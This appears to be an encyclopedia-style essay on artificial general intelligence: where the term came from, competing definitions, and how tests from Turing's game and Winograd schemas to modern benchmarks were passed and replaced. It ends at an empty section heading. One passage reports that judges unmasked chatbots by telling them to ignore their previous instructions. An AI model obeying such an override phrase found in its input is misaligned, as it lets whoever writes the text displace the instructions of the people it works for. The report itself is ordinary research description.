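# Artificial general intelligence as a threshold: why its tests keep changing and what reaching it would change

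## What people mean by artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Several large AI companies say they intend to build AGI, and in September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said they thought it had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Much of the argument over whether AGI is near, far off or already here arises because people often use the term for quite different machines.

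### Where the term came from

When John McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, he and his colleagues wanted machines with the whole of human intelligence. By about 2000, people were using the phrase for chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping malls. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site about why people still refuse to call GPT-6 AGI, gives this history. The original ambition had also become slightly embarrassing. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s people took anyone who talked about building real thinking machines for "a nutcase".

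The earliest known use of the longer phrase comes from outside that dispute, in Mark Gubrud's (1997) *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He meant "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", able to reason with general knowledge and usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that now calls for a human mind. Gubrud cared whether such a system could replace people in running a mine, flying a plane or planning a battle, because a war machine with no people in it could go into action "without delay or resistance". The system did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote his definition but drop the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound much more academic than it was.

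Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud, who pointed out in an online discussion some years later that he had used the term first. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with the aim of building AGI, TIME reports.

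Goertzel avoided the phrase "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, because it implied that existing programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue were weak. Philosophers also already used it for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He was never entirely happy with "artificial general intelligence" either, since "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general". The book set a demanding standard, requiring "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was built. Most definitions have since dropped self-understanding and concern what a system can do, leaving open how it does it.

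### Four families of definition

Current definitions fall into roughly four families, based on what would have to be measured. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts a larger set of definitions the same way. This is useful because two definitions can both use the phrase "human-level" while one concerns the quality of a system's output and the other how efficiently it learns. Aguilera Briones writes that three of the most cited recent proposals concern three different quantities rather than giving different estimates of one.

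The definitions closest to everyday usage compare a machine's mental abilities with a person's. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To meet this definition, a system would have to handle the kinds of task psychologists set for people, across ten areas that include reasoning, memory and vision. The group converts the results into a score out of 100%. The standard is the mental ability of one educated person, so it excludes physical skill and the combined expertise of all educated people.

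It is difficult to choose which people to compare AI with. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, sets a much higher standard in its overview *AGI*. It uses the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on difficult projects that last months. A machine could meet the first standard well before the second, and meeting either would count as "human level" in conversation.

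Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous" systems that do better than people at most "economically valuable work". To test a system against this definition, one would compare it with human workers in each occupation and see how often it does better. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had suggested a similar "employment test", which tracks the fraction of human jobs a machine can do acceptably, as the essay *agi (disambiguation)* recounts. The charter's wording is stricter than it looks, because "highly autonomous" rules out tools that need constant human help, and "economically valuable work" includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, many of which a system without a body could not do. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. According to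 heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence should be measured as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" rather than as skill, taking account of "priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the designers built in, experience is the practice the system has had, and generalization difficulty is roughly how much the new tasks differ from the practised ones. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge learn to play a new board game equally well, one after ten games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's view the one that needed ten games is far more intelligent. AGI would then be a system that learns unfamiliar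 tasks about as efficiently as people do.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, similarly complains in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet first. A system that had memorised enough to do most jobs competently could satisfy OpenAI's charter but fail Chollet's standard, while a quick learner that knew almost nothing might meet Chollet's standard but fail OpenAI's. *agi (disambiguation)* objects to Chollet's standard because most jobs also require initiative and dealing with other people, so success on unfamiliar puzzles may reveal little about usefulness.

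Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines "transformative AI" by its effect on history, as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He allows that such AI might lack many human abilities. METR lists some similar definitions with smaller effects, among them $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output. Evidence that AI had met such a definition would come from economic statistics, possibly long after engineers had switched the system on. Profit seems an especially poor sign of general intelligence because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions in economic value.

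The Huxiu essay divides the field differently, giving its fourth place to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" and emphasizes faster research. The essay also complains that the people setting the standard are the ones being tested against it. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but it applies less well to Hendrycks and colleagues, most of whom work at universities and nonprofits.

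### Breadth and level

Musser uses a pocket calculator and the first large language models to distinguish generality, which is how many things a system can do, from performance, which is how well it does them. A calculator does arithmetic better than any person but can do nothing else, so it has very high performance and almost no generality. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general because they would attempt a poem, a translation or a question about tax law, but they did most of these tasks poorly.

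*Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), classifies systems by performance and generality. An "Emerging" system performs at about the level of an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each system is also classed as either "narrow" or "general". The paper rates AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as Virtuoso and narrow, and ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals as Emerging and general. It classes a calculator as "No AI". Morris and colleagues suggest that most earlier notions of AGI correspond to a system that is Competent and general.

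Generality and performance are less independent than a grid with two axes suggests. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Morris and colleagues' definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches" a target level of performance, so the number of tasks depends on where the target is set. An early language model was general if the target was a recognisable attempt, but it could do very little as well as a median professional. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sets the target low. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Someone could accept everything he reports about those models and still think the target should be higher.

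Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object on different grounds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, arguing that generality comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they replace the choice between narrow and general with five grades based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

Confusing how broad a system's abilities are with how strong they are also leads people to set the bar for AGI higher. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, which is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every mental task. The pioneers expected machines to reach superintelligence eventually, but they did not equate it with AGI. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

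### The vocabulary of measurement

Researchers need an operational definition, meaning a measurement that would show whether an actual system fits any of these ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, credit a system with knowledge of physics if it earns the top mark on two American high-school physics exams and passes checks for memorisation.

Much of the measuring relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions and scores how well it works out what to do. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

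"Human level" can be given a number only relative to a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median of the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. The choice of group also matters, since a sample of specialists would put "human level" in a different place than a sample of the general public.

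The harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and may use. It can greatly affect the model's score. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues admit that it is somewhat odd to credit a model with more intelligence because of the software around it, much as it would be odd to say that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They would still test the whole system, because a bare model behaves differently from the product that people use.

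AI systems also tend to be uneven, far above human level in some areas and below it in others. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Gubrud expected something similar in 1997, when he wrote that AI would probably develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". This unevenness makes any single threshold hard to set, because somebody has to decide whether great strength in one area makes up for failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore warn against relying on their own total score, because a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia.

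### Existence and consequences

People who argue about AGI are often answering different questions. Some ask what would show that AGI exists, which depends on definitions and tests. Others ask what would follow if it did, and answering that requires evidence from companies, laboratories, labour markets and governments.

Karnofsky's definition combines a system's capability with its effects, since AI that changed nothing would not count as transformative. Morris and colleagues separate the two, leaving real-world deployment out of their criteria because legal, ethical or safety concerns might keep a capable system out of use. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say their score does not directly predict automation.

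AI with glaring gaps in its abilities might reorganise an industry, while a system that matched an educated adult on every test might change little for years. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that generality alone is not enough for a technology to change a whole society. It also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions. Gubrud, by contrast, thought that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because it would not get tired and its owners could copy it without a 20-year education. This prediction could be false even of a machine that fully met his definition.

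## The tests proposed since 1950 and what became of them

### Turing's imitation game

The best-known test of whether a machine can match a human mind is almost half a century older than the phrase "artificial general intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) raised the question "Can machines think?" An answer would need definitions of "machine" and "think", and taking those from ordinary usage would mean settling the question by opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He instead proposed a game to replace the question.

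In the game, an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, sends both of them typed questions, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later researchers mostly use a simpler version, in which a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

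The contestants typed their answers so that the interrogator could not judge them by looks or voice, and the questions could cover almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. His imaginary contestant declines the sonnet, solves the chess problem and, after about 30 seconds, gives an answer to the sum that is wrong by 100. Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to machines, since a machine could think quite differently from a person and lose. But he thought this need not be a worry if a machine could be built that played well. He therefore meant a pass to count in a machine's favour, even though a failure would prove little.

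Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Many people have since treated this as a pass mark, though he did not call it one, so a machine can "pass" by fooling three judges in ten. The paper was never meant to be relied on so heavily, according to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, a Communications of the ACM report on an October 2025 meeting at the Royal Society in London. Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor, told the meeting that the paper contains seven different imitation games and never mentions a "Turing Test". Turing's student Robin Gandy remembered him writing it quickly and with relish, as propaganda for computing.

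### ELIZA and the Loebner Prize

The chatbot ELIZA (Weizenbaum, 1966) was the first program to make people doubt Turing's test, though it was not built to pass it. ELIZA looked for key words in what a person typed, broke the sentence up by a rule attached to the key word, and put the pieces back together as a reply. "I am unhappy" might come back as a question about how long the person had been unhappy. In its best-known form, ELIZA played a psychotherapist, who can say very little and still seem attentive.

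Nobody who questioned ELIZA hard would have taken it for a person. Yet *Weizenbaum's Secretary* reproduces Weizenbaum's account of how his secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew what it was, typed in a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. People now call this readiness to see a mind in a simple program the ELIZA effect. This readiness was a serious problem for Turing's proposal, which relies on human judges. At the London meeting, the computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings".

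The Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the imitation game, ran from 1991 to 2019. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) summarises the complaints that untrained judges made quick decisions under tight constraints, which rewarded ELIZA-style tricks. Most of the programs relied on prewritten replies and failed to follow the conversation when a judge asked an open-ended question.

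*Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) recounts that in 2014, at a separate event at the Royal Society, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. That was enough to pass if one treats Turing's forecast as a pass mark, but almost no one in the field took it as a sign of intelligence.

### Chess and Go

Chess was a better candidate for a test of thought, because it is hard to play well by bluffing. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and so might prefer to talk about something other than chess.

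IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game chess match in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Go seemed a harder test for a while, because it has far too many possible moves for that kind of search. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo used neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself to pick out the few moves worth examining.

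In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) give the now usual verdict on chess and Go. The games were difficult problems, and AlphaGo's methods influenced much later research, but most people play both games badly and are no less intelligent for it. Kocijan and colleagues add that nobody had believed mastering these games was essential to building an intelligent machine. This is hindsight, as the remarks by Newell's group and Hofstadter show. Before 1997 it was reasonable to suspect that world-class chess required general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it did not. Musser describes the field as moving the boundary between people and machines after each such success to keep the two apart.

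### Winograd schemas

The next well-known test, by contrast, used a task that nearly everyone can do. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing Test and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated".

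Both sentences have the same grammar. To interpret them, the reader seems to need to know that fear of violence is a reason to refuse a permit, that people who advocate violence give others such a reason, and perhaps something about how city councils and demonstrators usually behave. Proponents of the test reasoned that a machine that could interpret both sentences correctly must have common sense. Pairing the sentences also defeated simple strategies. A program that always chose the nearest noun, for example, would get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50%, the same as guessing. People should score close to 100%.

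Levesque's rules excluded any pair that a program could solve from simple word associations. For example, "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" was excluded because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Good pairs were hard to write, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour.

At a 2016 contest held at a large AI conference, no system did much better than chance on the test. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original collection reached 57.1% in 2018. The best score rose to 72.5% by May 2019 and 90.1% by November. The highest-scoring systems were language models trained on enormous amounts of text and then on sentences similar to those in the test.

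Hofstadter had predicted this in an email to Davis in February 2011, saying that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would find ways to solve this one kind of puzzle without advancing language understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said it was the sort of problem a smart graduate student could crack, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to come anywhere near human scores.

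Kocijan later wrote a retrospective on the test with Davis and two other longtime proponents. They judged that it was natural for people and easy to mark, as they had hoped, but that it failed as a test of common sense. The systems of 2019 could resolve the pronoun in a sentence about a trophy that does not fit into a suitcase, but this did not guarantee that they could use the same facts to plan how to pack a suitcase. This judgement, which covered models up to 2022, is good evidence that a high score on these sentences does not require common sense, but it has no bearing on whether a model of late 2026 has any.

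### Language models take the Turing Test

The same kind of model revived interest in Turing's game. At first researchers mostly ran a two-party version, in which a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and actual humans 67% of the time. The two-party version is easier for the machine because the judge can compare it only with a general idea of what people are like.

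In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose results were first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen put a real person back into the comparison. Their participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

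All the language models were told to convince the judge that they were human and were given some background, such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B were also given the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older model, served as baselines. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. A score of 50% means they did no better than chance.

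| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 beat the real people it competed against when it used the persona, but without the persona it did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s.

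Rahimov and colleagues do not accept this as a proper pass. They object that the chats were short, that the same people served as judge and witness and could have confused the two roles, and that nobody was paid for a correct answer. Almost a quarter of judges picked ELIZA as the human, which suggests that some made little effort, though Jones and Bergen found in those conversations that many judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. In their own stricter test, Rahimov and colleagues gave each participant one role, quizzed them on the instructions, and paid judge and witness a 50-cent bonus if the judge was right. Judges identified the machine 93% of the time when it had no persona and 71% of the time when it had one.

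However, the machine was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen tested. The result shows that a careful set-up makes judges better, since the same model did much better in a two-minute chat with no human for comparison. But we can't infer from it whether careful judges would have identified GPT-4.5. Rahimov and colleagues also cite a three-party test without a time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, but that model is also older than GPT-4.5.

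Two later experiments used newer models and gave the judges more time. Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 205 new participants, who had to talk for a full 15 minutes. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, then ran a test in Finnish with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the machine, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They also had the model write its own persona, which partly answers the complaint that clever researchers had done the work for it.

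The judges' final verdicts were correct in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, but they do rule out anything like the 97% of the earlier test. Many judges looked for slang and colloquial grammar as signs of a human, but those who judged by language were wrong more often than right. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models worked better.

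So the objection about time is now much weaker, but the lack of incentives and expert judges is still a fair complaint. The most successful judges in Jones and Bergen's games typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, which works on some chatbots, but few judges thought of it. People whose job is to detect chatbots might do much better than students.

A stranger objection is that 73% is too high. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a perfect imitation should score 50%, because nothing can be more human than a human, so a higher score means something went wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each witness with their own picture of how people behave, and many real people do not fit it well. That seems right, but it changes what the result means, because judges who pick the machine as the human 73% of the time can tell the two apart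 and are labelling them the wrong way round.

Turing imagined judges asking about chess and arithmetic, but judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games and made small talk in 61%. Not knowing something was one of the better reasons for deciding that a witness was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Turing's own imagined contestant got a sum wrong. Segersven and Henttonen go further and treat the game as a measure of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular group. In an earlier test of this kind, among rock climbers, a model that had mastered climbing slang was found out because it could not talk convincingly about fear.

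Speakers at the London meeting concluded that the test should be retired. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, said there that the models arguably do pass, and that this is a reason to worry about people's gullibility. In Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, Jones describes a major criticism, that the test equates being intelligent with behaving intelligently, when one might want further conditions. Rapaport (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist, defends Turing on this point. He allows that language models may not be intelligent, but thinks what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take them to be intelligent. By this standard the test still measures something important, though the result is a fact about people as much as about machines.

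### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

While philosophers argued about imitation, most AI researchers had moved to written exams, which are easy to run and need no judges. GLUE, from 2018, combined nine language tasks, such as deciding whether a review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another, and one of the nine used reworked Winograd sentences. A high total score was supposed to show general-purpose language understanding. Models passed the human baseline within about a year, and the organisers brought out SuperGLUE, with eight harder tasks. *Beyond rating scales* reports that 20 models had surpassed human performance by September 2022, though the humans in that comparison were not experts.

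MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), released in 2020, was meant to measure broad academic knowledge. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPT-3, the leading model of the time, got about 44% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86% in early 2023, close to the roughly 90% that the test's makers estimated for experts in each subject.

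Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be the hardest exam of this type that anyone could still mark. Specialists around the world contributed questions at the edge of their fields, and the organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, kept those that the leading models got wrong. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of about 8% in the paper that introduced the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% in September 2026, according to the AGI Society. Two months later, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

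The rise is a little less steep than it looks. The two recent models could use tools, while the early ones had to answer unaided. The starting score was also low partly because the organisers had thrown out questions that the models of the day could answer. Even so, a system that answers three-quarters of these questions has a range of specialist knowledge that no single person has. Phan and colleagues had written in advance that a high score would show expert performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself show that AGI had arrived. Test makers rarely say this at the outset, and it was probably wise to do so after the Winograd schemas.

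### Jobs, degrees and coffee

Other proposed tests would have machines do things that people do in everyday life. Nobody has ever organised these as formal contests with rules and judges, so although they sound more decisive than exams, it is harder to tell whether a machine has passed them.

Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005 as a replacement for Turing's. *Artificial general intelligence* gives a version in which a machine passes if it does an economically important job at least as well as the people who hold that job. Taken literally, this is too easy, since an automatic telephone exchange would pass for doing switchboard operators' work faster than they did. Nilsson's own version avoids the problem by measuring the fraction of all jobs a machine can do, but this gives a scale with no obvious passing point. In late 2026 AI systems are clearly partway up the scale but not at the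 top, since many jobs require manual work. The leading models are uneven even at desk work. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer.

Goertzel's robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as everyone else and earn a degree. *Artificial general intelligence* notes that language models can now pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. This is true, but skipping the classes weakens the claim that they have passed the test. A student starts without knowing the subject, learns it over several years from lectures, books and laboratory work, and remembers the first year's material in the third. A model that knew the material before term began has shown only that it can pass the final exams. Exam results are enough to meet the test's demand for knowledge, but they leave open whether a model can learn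 as a student does, which is what the classes are for.

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar American home and make a cup of coffee. It must find the coffee maker, coffee, water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. Most ten-year-olds could do this, but a machine would need vision, movement and everyday knowledge, and the test is difficult to prepare for because every kitchen is different. The scores that the AGI Society collected for Astra cover reasoning, coding, browsing and other computer work, so they don't show whether it could pass. The society notes that Astra has no direct evaluations for several of the abilities people have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

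Even for the Turing Test, its table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, which matters if the claim is that one particular system is AGI. The society makes a similar point about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. If one program writes the proof, another chats like a teenager and a third makes coffee, the AI industry has passed three tests without any single system passing all of them.

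Two newer proposals are designed so that a system can't pass with a single skill. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and would count success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to that list in September 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that keeps Turing's judge but lets the judge set any task, which neither the machine nor the human competitor knows beforehand.

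## Why a passed test is replaced

It is hard to build a machine just to pass a test if the judge can set any task. Engineers had built machines for that purpose alone with chess and the Winograd schemas, and the systems that succeeded on the schemas had been trained on similar sentences. Researchers therefore had good reasons to stop treating some passes as signs of general intelligence. They may also have had worse reasons, such as vanity or money. Both kinds of reason look the same from outside, because either way a machine passes and people then ask for something harder.

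### What a pass is worth

A pass is evidence of general intelligence only if systems that lack it usually fail. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI systems are general, in whatever sense the test's makers have in mind, so that a system picked at random has a 10% chance of being general. If 95% of the general systems pass and 5% of the others do, then 95 general systems pass along with 45 of the other 900. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a system that passed is general:

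(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

Now suppose developers find out what the test contains and train for it, which raises the pass rate of the non-general systems to 60%. The general systems do as well as before, but 540 non-general systems now pass too, so the chance that a passing system is general falls to about 15%. A pass has lost most of its value as evidence, even though the questions and the marking are the same.

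| Non-general systems that pass | Chance of generality after a pass | Chance of generality after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 15% | 1.4% |

Failing the test is still almost as strong evidence against general intelligence as it was before. With a test like this, the probabilities justify citing failures while giving little weight to passes, even though doing so can seem inconsistent.

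Two people can agree on everything about the test and still disagree about whether the system is general, because they started with different estimates. After a pass on the weaker test, someone who had put the chance of generality at 50% would move to 61%, while the person who started at 10% would move only to 15%.

Hofstadter guessed, in effect, that a program without general intelligence would almost never become world chess champion. Deep Blue refuted this only because people had evidence from outside the game that it was narrow. Such evidence was easy to find for a chess computer but is much harder to find for a language model that can both draft a contract and debug a program. No test could persuade a critic who assumes from the start that no machine is general, because that critic will count every pass as a false alarm.

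### Leaked questions and practised ones

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in the data a model learned from. Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, which may well include a published exam. A model that has memorised the answers may not have even the narrow skill that the exam covers. Targeting, or training toward the test, means that developers have the system practise the same kind of task until it can do it. The system then has that skill, but it is a mistake to infer that it can therefore do other things.

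Test makers can limit contamination by keeping their questions secret. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 newly written easy questions, published 112 of them and held back the rest. Secrecy does less to prevent targeting, because the published questions are enough to show developers what to practise.

Altering a familiar question is another way to catch memorised answers. In 8% of the wrong answers on this exam, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the changed detail. A test that used only the original riddles would have marked some of these answers correct. Most of the errors had other causes.

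Developers can also make passes less informative by choosing which tests to report. A company that runs fifty benchmarks and advertises its ten best results will look more capable than if someone else had chosen the ten. Aguilera Briones objects to definitions based on performance on these grounds, arguing that a good score on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the person making the claim often picks the set.

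*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) quotes critics who go further and say that "endless benchmark targeting" gives little reason to expect language models to be intelligent at all. That claim is too strong if they mean that targeting counts against generality, because in the example above, a pass after targeted training still raised the probability from 10% to 15%.

### Full marks and dependable marks

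Researchers also replace benchmarks because of saturation, which can happen even when the questions have no flaws. A teacher who drops a spelling test because every pupil gets full marks still thinks the pupils can spell. But when an AI benchmark is replaced, people often act as if passing it no longer counts as an achievement.

The replacement test usually starts with low scores because its makers design it that way. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also needed "shock value", their term for a question that a leading model would look absurd getting wrong. Embarrassing failures on their exam are therefore to be expected, and the useful information is how often they happen and whether the same model makes the same mistake again.

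Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right on a single try, or how often it is right at least once in several tries. Kelly and colleagues wanted to know how often a model is right on every try. They wrote 136 groups of four questions, with each group testing the same simple skill using different names, pictures or wording. For one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, without tools, and the researchers calculated the chance that it would get all four questions in a group right four times each, for a total of sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

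The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and in every group each of them got at least one answer right. When they had to be right all sixteen times, their average fell to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among those five, trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. By changing the scoring rule, the researchers could still clearly separate the models on a benchmark that had looked nearly solved.

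Part of the drop occurs because small error rates add up over sixteen answers. If Astra's mistakes had fallen at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would have given it about 70% on the stricter measure. It scored 92.4% instead, because it mostly got the same few questions wrong each time. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Users can learn to avoid the first kind of question, but they can't easily predict when a model will fail on the second.

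About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading pictures, and letting a model reason for longer did little to fix them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score fell by 42 points on mathematics and rule-following but by only 3 on vision.

The comparison with people is weaker than the exam's title suggests. Four people attempted one question from each group, and 90.8% of their answers were right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The researchers had already removed every group whose question fewer than three of the four people answered correctly. Some human mistakes in the larger pool of candidate questions were as odd as the models'. When asked about a treaty that never existed, for example, three of four people named a real one.

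No person was asked the same question sixteen times, so the exam doesn't show whether models are less dependable than people. Someone who made random mistakes on 9.2% of answers would get all sixteen right in only about 21% of attempts, although a person who has understood an easy question once will probably get it right again. The exam is still good evidence that models are less dependable than their usual scores suggest.

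### Vanity and money

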